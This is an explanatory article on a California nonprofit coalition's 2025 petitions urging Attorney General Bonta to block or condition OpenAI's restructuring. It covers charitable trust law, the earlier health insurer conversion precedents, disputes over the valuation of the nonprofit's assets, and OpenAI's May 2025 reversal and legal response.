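# The California nonprofit coalition's petitions over OpenAI's restructuring

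## The plan the coalition opposed and the law it relied on

In January and April 2025, a coalition of California foundations, community groups and labor unions asked the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to halt the restructuring of OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI started as a charity, and that charity still legally controlled the business at the time of the petitions. The coalition argued that the restructuring would give private investors assets meant for the public, and it wanted Bonta to block the plan until an independent valuation and safeguards were in place. The San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity led the coalition, which was called EyesOnOpenAI by August 2025. The coalition called the restructuring a "conversion" from nonprofit to for-profit, but OpenAI rejects that term and calls it a "recapitalization". On October 27, 2025, OpenAI and Bonta agreed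 to a memorandum of understanding that set the conditions on which he did not object to the restructuring.

### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2024

OpenAI's nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., is a Delaware charity founded in 2015. In a December 27, 2024 post, *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it began as a lab with no products or revenue, and that its founders expected progress to depend more on top researchers' ideas than on large computers. It raised $137 million in cash donations and received computing credits from cloud companies. Its stated goal was to develop digital intelligence to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

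By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors would not give that much, so the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary, the capped-profit company, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit. For the first investors the limit was 100 times their stake, so someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion before the nonprofit received anything from that investment. Any returns above the limit belonged to the nonprofit.

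The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, a managing entity with the power to govern the subsidiary. It therefore held two possibly valuable rights, a claim on profits beyond the caps and control of the company, and nobody had publicly priced either.

In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its power over the company to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. A majority of employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and directors who had voted him out lost their seats. Critics took this as proof that the nonprofit had little control in practice. Investors continued to fund the company, which raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion.

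In the December 2024 post, OpenAI proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The PBC would issue ordinary shares, without caps on returns. OpenAI's reason was that investors were willing to put in far larger sums but, at that scale, wanted conventional equity. The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for shares in the PBC, at a valuation "determined by independent financial advisors", and OpenAI predicted that the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced in history. The nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science, while the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business".

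Those last words became the center of the dispute. The coalition read them as the end of nonprofit control. Reporters at the news site The Markup were more careful and noted that OpenAI had not announced a transfer of control to the for-profit. The coalition's reading was the more natural one. Although the post does not specify who would choose the PBC's directors, it lists no power that the nonprofit would keep over the company apart from its shares. It also presents the existing arrangement, in which the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the for-profit, as a shortcoming to fix.

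### Charitable trusts and the Attorney General's powers

In a trust, one party holds title to property for the benefit of another. A trust is charitable when the property serves a public purpose. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* (2017), the law similarly treats the assets of a charity organized as a corporation as irrevocably dedicated to charitable purposes. Directors who no longer want to run the charity may dissolve it, but they must then transfer its assets to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes. No one may take the assets for private gain.

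OpenAI wanted to create a Delaware public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company. In California, the same term refers to the usual legal form of a charity.

The coalition had good grounds for asking a California official to supervise OpenAI, a Delaware charity. California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which begins at section 12580 of the Government Code, covers some out-of-state charities. FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* shows that the act's definition of a charitable corporation includes out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold property in California for charitable purposes. OpenAI registered to do business in California in January 2016 and lists a California address as its principal office.

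The act gives the Attorney General "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 12598*. He may investigate whether a charity is following its founding documents, and under Public.Law's *Government Code section 12588* he may summon people to testify under oath and produce records. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 12591*, no court can modify or end a charitable trust unless he is a party to the case. He may also sue for the return of charitable funds, orders forbidding particular acts, the removal of directors or the dissolution of the charity, and he can recover his costs if he wins.

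The public has no comparable power. The California Department of Justice's presentation to the state Senate, *Attorney General's Supervision of Charities, Charitable Trusts, and Professional Fundraisers*, cites a 1964 California Supreme Court decision, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, to explain why. The Attorney General represents the public because usually nobody else is willing to take on the burden of a lawsuit or could properly speak for the public. The coalition therefore wrote to the Attorney General to try to persuade him.

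According to the guide, an audit by that official's office can take from six months to a few years, and many cases end in an informal settlement. The guide also describes investigations and their findings as confidential unless the office brings a formal enforcement action, so a petitioner may never learn what the evidence was.

The law also did not clearly require the Attorney General's consent to OpenAI's plan. A charity formed in California needs his written consent before it converts to a business corporation, and the guide notes that in complex conversions of large charities he usually requires independent appraisals or other evidence of fairness. But the guide describes these consent rules as applying to corporations formed in California, and OpenAI's nonprofit was formed elsewhere and did not plan to change its own legal form. California corporate law can sometimes apply to a charity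 formed elsewhere, particularly one with little connection to its home state. Without a clear consent requirement, though, Bonta could not stop the plan simply by withholding consent and would have to bargain or go to court.

### The health conversions of the 1990s

For a model of what Bonta should do, the coalition looked to California's health insurers. It was an analogy that OpenAI would later dispute.

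Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993. State regulators at first approved this without requiring any formal distribution of assets to charity. *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), a state-by-state survey by the consumer health group Community Catalyst, reports that the Department of Corporations, which oversaw health plans, later decided that the transaction had failed to protect the charity's assets. Blue Cross offered $100 million. The commissioner refused, hired independent consultants to work on the valuation and the design of the foundations that would receive the money, and negotiated. Blue Cross eventually gave up all its assets, worth more than $3.2 billion.

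The money went to two new foundations, The California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, and most of it was in shares. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) reported that regulators required Blue Cross to devote its 80 percent stake in WellPoint to charity. The California HealthCare Foundation received the stock, sold it over several years and passed a net $2.5 billion to The California Endowment.

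Phil Isenberg, who chaired the Assembly's Judiciary Committee during the negotiations, told the magazine Governing that it was preposterous to think Blue Cross's executives were entitled to the money. WellPoint's general counsel replied that charity had benefited from the company's good performance. Both may be right, since a charity that receives shares instead of a fixed amount of cash also gains from the company's later growth.

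The earlier conversion of Health Net, another insurer, created The California Wellness Foundation in 1992. According to the coalition, the foundation received $300 million in cash and 80 percent of the new company's stock. Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders, gave a lower estimate for the whole transaction, about $350 million at first, which grew to more than $1 billion after later mergers. *Our Story*, the foundation's own history, gives part of the credit for its fair endowment to activists who fought for it.

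In 1996 the legislature passed Isenberg's bill *AB 3101* (Open States, 1996), which requires nonprofits that run health facilities to get the Attorney General's written consent before they transfer a material part of their assets or control to a for-profit company. The Attorney General must first hold a public meeting. When the governor signed the bill, California Healthline quoted a lawyer who saw it as writing into law what the Attorney General was already doing.

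The coalition overstated this law when it told Bonta that it required an independent assessment of fair market value. The current text, in the California Department of Justice's *Corporations Code*, defines fair market value as the most likely price between a prudent, informed buyer and seller in a competitive and open market. Fair market value is one of several factors for the Attorney General to weigh, and he has "sole discretion" over whether to hire outside experts. The law also covers only health facilities, so it is weak authority for a duty to value OpenAI independently.

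Blue Cross is the better precedent. There too, a charity controlled a for-profit subsidiary that held the business, and the state obtained the full value before any special statute existed. The Department of Corporations, which regulated the health plan industry, led those negotiations, whereas the coalition believed that only the Attorney General could act on OpenAI.

### Public Citizen's letters and the state's first questions

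Public Citizen, a national consumer advocacy group, approached Bonta a year before the coalition did. On January 9, 2024, its president, Robert Weissman, asked him to investigate whether OpenAI should keep its nonprofit status after the Altman affair (Insurance Journal, 2024). The group sent further letters in March and June. In the June letter, which it summarized in *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation*, it called for dissolving the nonprofit if it no longer served its purpose and giving the value of its assets to another charity, such as a foundation for AI ethics and safety.

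In a fourth letter, on September 30, 2024, Weissman wrote that buyers who acquire control of a company normally pay a premium of 20 to 30 percent of its value (Public Citizen, 2024). Investors were then reportedly valuing the for-profit at $150 billion, which implied a premium of $30 billion to $45 billion. He treated $30 billion as a minimum and argued for more because the new owners, unlike the nonprofit, would be free to pursue profit, and because the nonprofit should be compensated separately for losing its claim to returns above the caps.

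The estimate is useful mainly because it separates the value of control from the value of a share in profits, but it is a rough valuation. The percentages come from ordinary takeovers, few of which involve a seller legally bound to put a mission ahead of profit. Investors had also reportedly made the new funding conditional on removing the profit cap, so the starting figure of $150 billion already reflected part of the change Weissman was trying to price.

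His next letter, Public Citizen's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, went to the attorneys general of California and Delaware and addressed who should receive the money. Altman sat on the nonprofit's board and seemed likely to run the new company, perhaps with a stake of his own. Weissman therefore argued that the two entities could not bargain at arm's length, and that an outside valuer they hired would have the same conflict. This objection bears on OpenAI's later promise of independent financial advisors because it concerns who appoints them.

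On December 6, 2024, Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy attorney general in Bonta's office, had already written to OpenAI for details of its restructuring plan, the value of its assets and how it meant to transfer assets out of the nonprofit. He set a deadline of January 8, 2025, and cited clauses in the charity's articles that irrevocably dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* disclosed the letter. The office would not tell the reporters whether OpenAI had answered, citing an ongoing investigation.

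### The coalition's letter of January 29, 2025

Three weeks after that deadline, the coalition sent its first letter, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025). The first page is misdated January 29, 2024, but the following pages have the correct date. Twenty-seven leaders of organizations signed the letter. Fred Blackwell signed for the San Francisco Foundation, which makes grants and works on policy in the Bay Area, and Orson Aguilar signed for LatinoProsperity, a national nonprofit that campaigns to close the Latino wealth gap. Leaders of the Asian Law Caucus, TechEquity, PICO California and the James Irvine Foundation also signed, but no labor union did at this stage.

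Two of the signatories, The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation, were created through the Blue Cross and Health Net conversions, so they could show what the remedy had produced but were not neutral judges of it.

The coalition's legal argument began with the charity's certificate of incorporation, which limits it to charitable purposes, and the federal rule against private inurement, which bars a charity's earnings from going to insiders. The coalition thought the 2019 structure was already suspect under that rule because investors could earn so much before the public saw any benefit. It considered the new plan worse because a PBC must weigh shareholders' interests, while charitable assets must serve only charitable purposes. It therefore argued that OpenAI could not lawfully transfer its operations and intellectual property to such a company, and said the plan violated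 California's charitable trust principles "on its face".

Parts of this argument are loose. The coalition complained of "equal consideration" for shareholders and the public, but the Delaware statute it quoted calls for balancing and sets no weights. In a footnote, the coalition claimed that only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, but it left the placeholder "CITE" where the authority should be. More seriously, it treated the $157 billion valuation as the nonprofit's own, and its press release, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI's Charitable Assets* (2025), gave the figure as an upper estimate of "nonprofit assets". Investors had put that price on the company, in which they and the employees also held large claims. Public Citizen had distinguished the company's value from the nonprofit's. The coalition's figure makes some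 sense if everything the company built is charitable property, which the coalition assumed in its letter without arguing for it. The figure is far too high if the nonprofit owned only its control rights and its share of the profits.

The coalition asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI's past operations and its plans complied with the law on nonprofit assets. His office was already investigating, so the request was new mainly in its attention to the past. The coalition also asked him to sue to block the restructuring, which it said should go forward only if charitable assets were protected by "appropriate independent valuation" and by governance free from profit-seeking incentives.

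The second request is milder than the argument before it. If the plan broke the law on its face, no appraisal could make it legal, yet the coalition was prepared to accept a restructuring on the right terms. This matches the health precedents, where the state let the insurers convert and made sure that charity received the value. It also brought the coalition closer to the position of OpenAI, which had promised a fair and independent valuation. The letter left open who should choose the valuer and whether the existing nonprofit could be trusted with the proceeds.

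The signatories asked Bonta for a meeting and said a formal complaint would follow. The complaint came in April. By then, more than 50 labor and nonprofit organizations had joined the appeal, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

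## What the April 2025 petition argued and demanded

On April 9, 2025, the coalition filed its formal 29-page complaint, the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). In it, the coalition accused OpenAI of letting private parties profit from charitable assets and asked Bonta to sue. In January, the coalition had been ready to accept a restructuring with an independent valuation and better governance. Now it also wanted Bonta to transfer the assets from OpenAI's nonprofit to charities with no ties to the company.

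### The signatories and the legal force of the petition

The signature list has 62 lines, but Fair Housing Advocates of Northern California, the Kapor Foundation and United Domestic Workers each appear twice, so 59 organizations signed. Unions signed for the first time: the California Teamsters Public Affairs Council, the UFCW Western States Council (food and retail workers) and United Domestic Workers (home care workers). Large grantmakers such as the California Community Foundation and the Omidyar Network signed too.

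The coalition called its filing an administrative petition, a formal step that would oblige the Attorney General to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). But the coalition cited no statute that sets a deadline or a form for the response, and under section 12588 of the Government Code, which it cited as authority for an investigation, the Attorney General "may" investigate. Bonta could have replied with a short letter and declined to sue. The coalition had few other routes, however. KQED reported on the same day that AB 501, a state bill to block the restructuring, had become a bill about aircraft liens.

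The coalition first had to explain why California law applied to OpenAI, a Delaware charity. Under the internal affairs doctrine, a corporation's home state regulates its internal business, such as bylaws and board meetings. The coalition cited a California appellate decision, *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), for an exception where another state has a more significant relationship to the dispute. Because OpenAI had its headquarters and operations in California and had built up its assets there, the coalition argued that California law governed the charitable trust, while Delaware law governed the bylaws. This division is sensible, but a board's decision to restructure could count as either an internal matter or a charitable trust matter.

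### The charitable trust argument

The coalition started from the claim that a charitable trust covered everything the nonprofit had in 2019: its donations, intellectual property, operations and staff. The nonprofit had received almost $50 million in donations in 2018 alone. The coalition's list of the nonprofit's research products included OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for testing AI systems that learn by trial and error; OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2; and GPT-2, a language model that preceded ChatGPT.

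The donations and software clearly fall under such a trust. Employees are harder to include because they are not property and can leave. A larger gap is that even if the trust covered everything the nonprofit had in 2019, it would not automatically cover what the company later built with investors' money, including ChatGPT.

In 2019 the nonprofit moved its staff, work and computing resources into the capped-profit company. The coalition considered this "technically acceptable" only because the nonprofit's board controlled the new company. It relied on two federal tax cases, *St. David's Health Care System v. United States* and *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner*, about nonprofit health providers that went into business with for-profit firms. If that control made the transfer lawful, losing it would turn the transfer into a diversion of charitable assets.

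A charity may sell its property at a fair price, and the trust then attaches to whatever it receives. The coalition did not show that the nonprofit had received too little, but it asked Bonta to find out whether the two sides had negotiated at arm's length. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) answered that the nonprofit had received equity at an independently assessed fair market value.

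The coalition also argued that control had failed in practice. Its main example was the reversal of Altman's firing in November 2023. The board had said he was "not consistently candid" with it, but Microsoft, the company's main investor, joined the staff in pressing for his return. Microsoft gained an observer's seat on the board and kept it for about eight months. The coalition added that Altman had not told the board he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund with $175 million of commitments by May 2023. It also noted that in 2024 OpenAI disbanded a safety team less than a year after promising it 20 percent of the company's computing resources.

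These events are good evidence that the board could not remove Altman against the wishes of staff and investors, but weaker evidence of a breach of trust. The board kept all its legal powers, and any employer might back down when most of its staff threaten to leave. The coalition blamed the threat on the employees' financial stakes, but its only evidence for this motive was that the stakes existed.

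This part of the petition also contains a factual error. The coalition wrote that Altman and other executives released a fuller version of GPT-2 without informing the board, which learned of the release on Twitter. The news report it cited is about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, not the release of GPT-2 in 2019. The real incident supports the same point about an uninformed board, but the mistake is easy to find and gives readers reason to check the petition's other claims.

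The coalition next objected to a change in OpenAI's commitment to open source, the practice of publishing technology so that anyone can use it. In its 2015 certificate, the nonprofit committed to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In 2020 it replaced this with a promise to seek to distribute the technology for the public benefit. The coalition called the change an illegal diversion because OpenAI then used earlier donations, and the products they had paid for, for a different purpose. It cited *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), in which a California appeal court ruled that a charity formed to run a hospital could not spend its assets on medical clinics, however desirable the clinics were. The coalition inferred a profit motive because the change followed Microsoft's first investment, of $1 billion, in 2019.

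The open source commitment is the weakest part of the trust argument. The words "seek to" and "when applicable" always left the board wide discretion. The coalition conceded that there are serious concerns about open source AI, and none of its demands would have restored the commitment.

The petition's last charge was that OpenAI's December 2024 plan would end nonprofit control altogether. Because the coalition had argued that the 2019 transfer was conditional on nonprofit control, it called the new plan a "prima facie violation" of charitable trust law. This charge depended on OpenAI keeping that part of the plan, which it changed within a month of the petition.

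### The public duty of a PBC

OpenAI's plan would have put a public benefit corporation (PBC) in charge of the business, and a PBC's directors must take the public benefit into account. The coalition argued that nobody could hold them to this duty. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* largely supports that argument. Section 365 requires directors to balance three interests, but they owe no duty to any member of the public because of the stated benefit. They satisfy their duties to shareholders and the company if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it.

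Section 367 limits who can sue over the balancing duty. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the shares, a stake that would be worth $6 billion at a $300 billion valuation. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. The January letter had not cited this authority.

The coalition still overstated its case when it wrote that the PBC would have no obligation to advance the public good. Under section 365, directors "shall" balance the three interests. The coalition also left out two exceptions: a failure to balance can count as disloyalty if a director has a conflict of interest or if the company's certificate provides for it.

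More importantly, the coalition overlooked that the nonprofit would itself be a shareholder. With at least 2 percent of the PBC, it could sue the directors, and the Attorney General, who supervises charities, could press it to do so. This would work only if the nonprofit's board were willing to confront the company, and the coalition did not expect it to be.

### The federal tax argument

The coalition also argued that OpenAI's nonprofit was "clearly in violation" of its federal tax-exempt status, expanding on its January argument about private inurement. The coalition's main evidence was how profits would be divided. By its account, Microsoft had invested $13 billion and would receive up to 75 percent of profits until it recovered that sum. Microsoft would then receive 49 percent, and the nonprofit 2 percent, until Microsoft reached a cap of about $92 billion.

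The coalition acknowledged that the terms were not entirely public, and its sources for them were poor: the investment site Motley Fool, Yahoo Finance, an article by a venture capital firm and a blog post by the AI researcher Gary Marcus. It cited a Reddit post for the history of Microsoft's investments. These sources were enough to justify asking for an investigation, since the Attorney General could demand the actual contracts, but they did not justify the coalition's use of the word "clearly".

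The figures also weaken another coalition complaint, that OpenAI had set its profit caps "preposterously high". That was a fair description of the first investors' cap, which was 100 times their stake. But Microsoft's cap of $92 billion is only about seven times its $13 billion investment, and a company worth $300 billion might plausibly pay that much. Once all investors had reached their caps, the remaining profits would belong to the nonprofit, so its 2 percent share was temporary.

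The legal argument also had problems. The rule against private inurement concerns insiders, but Microsoft was an outside investor that had paid for its share of the profits. A related rule covers benefits to outsiders but allows those incidental to the charity's work. Another problem was that the Internal Revenue Service decides who qualifies for federal exemption. OpenAI later pointed out that Bonta's own office had taken this position in April 2025. The coalition had tried to avoid this problem by presenting the federal cases as a guide to state law.

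### What the coalition demanded

The coalition asked Bonta to conduct an investigation with fact-finding, discovery and forensic accounting, and to file a legal action against OpenAI. The legal action was to secure:

- an injunction, or court order, against the restructuring until OpenAI had fully addressed all concerns about charitable assets, control and purpose;
- a full accounting of all assets received, disbursed, invested and developed;
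- a fair market valuation of the charitable assets that includes the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI's direction and operations, and that comes to at least $97.4 billion, the amount Elon Musk and other investors had bid for them;
- the transfer of all charitable assets to new or existing charities that are fully independent of OpenAI and have strong independent boards, along with the skills, internal controls and track record to advance the charitable purposes.

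The last demand is ambiguous because control of OpenAI was one of the assets. A new charity that received control would govern OpenAI, but if investors bought control instead, the charity would receive money or shares and have no say in the business. The coalition's press release, San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, suggests a payout, since it refers to transferring the "assessed value" of the assets. Fred Blackwell, the foundation's chief executive, also told Politico that the coalition was not trying to stop the conversion, according to the foundation's *News Round-Up*.

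OpenAI could hardly have made such a payment in cash, since by the coalition's figures it lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. The new charities would probably have had to accept shares, as the foundations did in the health conversions, but the coalition did not discuss the form of payment.

The phrase "new or existing" also left open whether signatories could benefit. The San Francisco Foundation, the California Community Foundation and The California Endowment all manage charitable money, and the coalition did not rule them out as recipients. Nothing in the petition suggests that they wanted the assets, and the coalition's own reading of *Queen of Angels* would have made it difficult for them to qualify. Recipients would have to pursue the nonprofit's purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, and general grantmaking in California might not meet that requirement.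 Still, the coalition could easily have removed the doubt by excluding its members.

### Control value and the Musk bid

Control value is what the right to direct a company is worth, beyond a share of its profits. If two owners are each entitled to a tenth of the profits, but only one can appoint the directors and decide what the company sells, that owner's stake is worth more. In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed to give the nonprofit shares for its existing interest, without saying whether it would pay anything extra for control. The coalition was right to raise this, because if the nonprofit gave up control for nothing, the investors would gain a valuable right at the charity's expense.

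The coalition offered no method for pricing control and used Musk's bid to set a minimum value for all the charitable assets combined. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and by then ran a competitor, xAI. Mathews (2025), in *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI*, described his February 2025 offer as a surprise hostile bid for OpenAI's operating assets, made with a group of investors. Altman immediately rejected it.

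An offer is useful evidence of fair market value. But Musk was suing OpenAI, and his price may have reflected the value to him of taking over a rival. Nobody tested the offer in negotiations, and OpenAI called it a sham.

Five days after the petition, Bonta's office refused to let Musk sue OpenAI on the state's behalf, writing that he appeared to want the charitable assets "for his own use" (MLex, *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI*, 2025). This makes Musk a poor representative of the public, but it also suggests that he was serious about buying. A stronger objection to the minimum is that it would prejudge the valuation, because the coalition wanted an independent appraisal but had already decided the lowest result it would accept.

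The minimum also became a smaller share of OpenAI's value as the company grew. The $97.4 billion bid equaled about 62 percent of that value in October 2024 but only 32 percent in March 2025, although the nonprofit's rights had not changed. Public Citizen estimated that buyers pay a premium of 20 to 30 percent for control, which allows a rough calculation of how much of the bid would be left to cover the nonprofit's claim on profits.

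| | October 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation of the whole company | $157 billion | $300 billion |
| $97.4 billion as a share of that valuation | 62% | 32% |
| Control premium at 20 to 30 percent | $31–47 billion | $60–90 billion |
| Remainder for the claim on profits | $50–66 billion | $7–37 billion |

At the March valuation, as little as $7 billion would remain for the nonprofit's entire claim on profits, including all profits above the investors' caps. The premium is only a rough guide, but $97.4 billion looks low on these assumptions.

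The coalition used a much larger number in its publicity. The San Francisco Foundation's release put OpenAI's charitable assets at "up to $300 billion", and Blackwell spoke of "over $300 billion". Like the $157 billion in January, this was the value of the whole company, not of the nonprofit's stake. It also included $40 billion of new investment, which was not charitable property. The coalition cited a report that SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, would invest that sum at a valuation of $260 billion, bringing the total to $300 billion.

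The $300 billion figure is also hard to reconcile with the coalition's complaint that the nonprofit would receive only 2 percent of profits for the foreseeable future. The coalition was more careful in the petition itself, where it valued OpenAI at $300 billion and put the charitable assets at a minimum of about a third of that.

### The alternative of keeping nonprofit control

Two weeks after the petition, another group wrote to Bonta and Delaware's Attorney General, Kathleen Jennings, proposing a different remedy. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, signed the letter, Not for Private Gain (2025). The signatories also included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the law professor Lawrence Lessig.

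Both groups wanted to stop the restructuring and considered a PBC's public duty too weak. The experts added that lawsuits would tend to push directors toward profit, because only shareholders could sue over the balancing duty. Both quoted a sentence from the *Holt* decision saying that charities must use contributions only for the purposes for which they received them.

The experts concluded from that sentence that the nonprofit must not sell control at all. Its purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and they argued that no amount of money would serve that purpose as well as control of a leading AI company. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for nuclear safety selling its control over the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. They asked the two officials to keep the nonprofit in charge, preserve the profit caps and ensure that any AGI would belong to the nonprofit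 or a similar body. They also called for the nonprofit's board to have its own staff and budget, and for the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring.

The two groups disagreed mainly about whether the nonprofit could be repaired. The coalition believed that investors and management had captured it, so independent charities would serve the public better. The experts thought that the right directors, with enough resources and state oversight, could still use the nonprofit's powers. The nonprofit's purpose concerns AI itself, and a payout fits that purpose poorly because it would fund independent charities but give them no say in how OpenAI develops the technology. Keeping control in the nonprofit fits better, but it helps only if the directors can overrule staff and investors, which they could not do in November 2023.

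## OpenAI's response and the coalition's reply, March to October 2025

OpenAI met with members of the coalition in March 2025, after the January letter, but the coalition still filed its petition in April. Over the next two months OpenAI appointed advisers from California's nonprofit world, changed its plan, and sent Bonta a legal rebuttal of the coalition's case.

### The advisory commission

On April 15, six days after the petition, OpenAI (2025) named the members of a commission to advise its nonprofit on philanthropy. They were Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union; Monica Lozano, a former newspaper publisher and foundation president; Robert Ross, a former president of The California Endowment; and Jack Oliver, a lawyer and investor who had co-chaired the anti-poverty ONE Campaign. Daniel Zingale, another former executive of The California Endowment, convened the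 group.

Ross had run the California Endowment for more than two decades. The endowment had signed both of the coalition's filings and was itself created through the Blue Cross conversion. OpenAI had therefore hired two people who knew exactly what a conversion could pay for, although we can't tell from their old jobs what they thought of the coalition's case.

The commission had 90 days to gather views from community groups and report to the nonprofit's board on how its philanthropy could help in areas such as health, education and science. Its assignment did not include valuing the nonprofit's assets or judging the restructuring. Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity called the commission "a calculated distraction" from the misuse of charitable assets, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers*. He was right that advice on spending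 money could not settle how much the nonprofit was owed. But the petition cannot have prompted the commission, because OpenAI had announced plans for it at the start of April.

Goldman (2025) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, expected the commission's input to shape the nonprofit "well before the end of 2025". The commission asked a long list of organizations for ideas, and OpenAI later told Bonta that the list included every petitioner.

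In their July 16 report, Huerta, Lozano and colleagues (2025) proposed, among other things, a "Philanthropy Corps" of OpenAI researchers and others who would bring AI expertise to charities. They also urged OpenAI to strengthen the nonprofit's independence and its commitment to its mission, safety and accountability. By then, independence was the coalition's main concern too, but it wanted to secure this by moving the assets elsewhere.

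### The May 5 reversal

On May 5, less than four weeks after the petition, OpenAI (2025) announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. The capped-profit company would still become a PBC, as planned in December, and the nonprofit would still receive shares in it, in an amount "supported by independent financial advisors".

OpenAI still planned to remove the caps on investors' returns. Altman told employees that caps had made sense when a single AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. Removing them could cost the nonprofit a great deal. If a first-round investment of $10 million eventually earned $5 billion, a cap of 100 times the stake would leave the investor with $1 billion and the nonprofit with $4 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor would keep all $5 billion, and the nonprofit would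 gain only through its own shares. Whether that is a fair exchange depends on how many shares the nonprofit receives, and OpenAI gave no figure.

SoftBank could take back $10 billion of its investment if the restructuring did not go ahead, but it seemed untroubled. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025), an article from the newsletter Obsolete, quoted its finance chief as saying that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed".

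The coalition was not satisfied either. In press statements collected by the San Francisco Foundation, Blackwell welcomed that OpenAI was responding to questions but said the announcement did not address the nonprofit's independence from profit-seeking. He wanted OpenAI to hand its charitable assets to "an independent public trust" with no links to any for-profit interest.

OpenAI said on May 5 that it had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those civic leaders may well have included the petitioners, whom OpenAI's lawyers called "civic and nonprofit leaders" ten days later. The coalition has called itself a driving force behind the change, and it deserves some of the credit.

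The two attorneys general probably mattered more than the coalition, which could only ask them to go to court. Bonta's office had also started asking questions nearly eight weeks before the coalition's first letter. After the reversal, Delaware Attorney General Jennings said she would check whether the nonprofit "retains appropriate control over the for-profit entity", according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). The December plan would have had trouble passing that test.

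OpenAI was also under pressure from others. Fortune (2025) listed AI safety advocates, competitors and Musk, whose lawsuit was still pending, among the plan's opponents. The coalition wanted independent charities to receive the assets, but OpenAI instead agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. Not for Private Gain, by former employees and other experts, had asked for that less than two weeks earlier. The coalition's most likely contribution was to make the original plan politically harder to pursue in California, by bringing unions and large foundations into a dispute that had mostly involved AI experts, Musk and Public Citizen.

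### OpenAI's letter of May 15: conversion and control

OpenAI answered the petition in a 13-page letter to Bonta, signed by Ann O'Leary of Jenner & Block and William Savitt of Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. The lawyers declined to argue about whether California or Delaware law applied, or about the limits of Bonta's authority, because OpenAI was cooperating with both states. This was prudent, since challenging Bonta's authority might have antagonized him and conceding it could have hurt OpenAI later. The lawyers also did not answer the coalition's complaint about open source.

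The lawyers' main factual claim was that OpenAI planned no conversion. They called it "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. But this was a fair reading of OpenAI's published plan when the coalition wrote it on April 9. The lawyers themselves wrote that the board had decided "this month" to keep the nonprofit in control, which was after the coalition filed its petition.

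OpenAI had a better case about the word "conversion". Even under the December plan, the nonprofit would have remained a nonprofit, and only its subsidiary would have changed legal form. The lawyers wrote that the subsidiary "will be converted" into a PBC, so the two sides disagreed more about which entity the word described than about what would happen.

The letter also disclosed that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The PBC would need the nonprofit's consent for significant decisions, including a sale of the company or a change to its mission. These powers are substantial and answer the coalition's April charge that the nonprofit would have no say.

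The restructuring would change the nonprofit's control, although OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the PBC would operate under it "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today". The capped-profit company's operating agreement put its duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, whereas PBC directors must balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who favored profit too much, but it could not release them from the duty to consider shareholders' interests. Tyler Whitmer of Not for Private Gain told Obsolete that the power to hire and fire directors was "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit already had. His group proposed writing the mission's priority over profit into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, but OpenAI's lawyers did not offer to do so.

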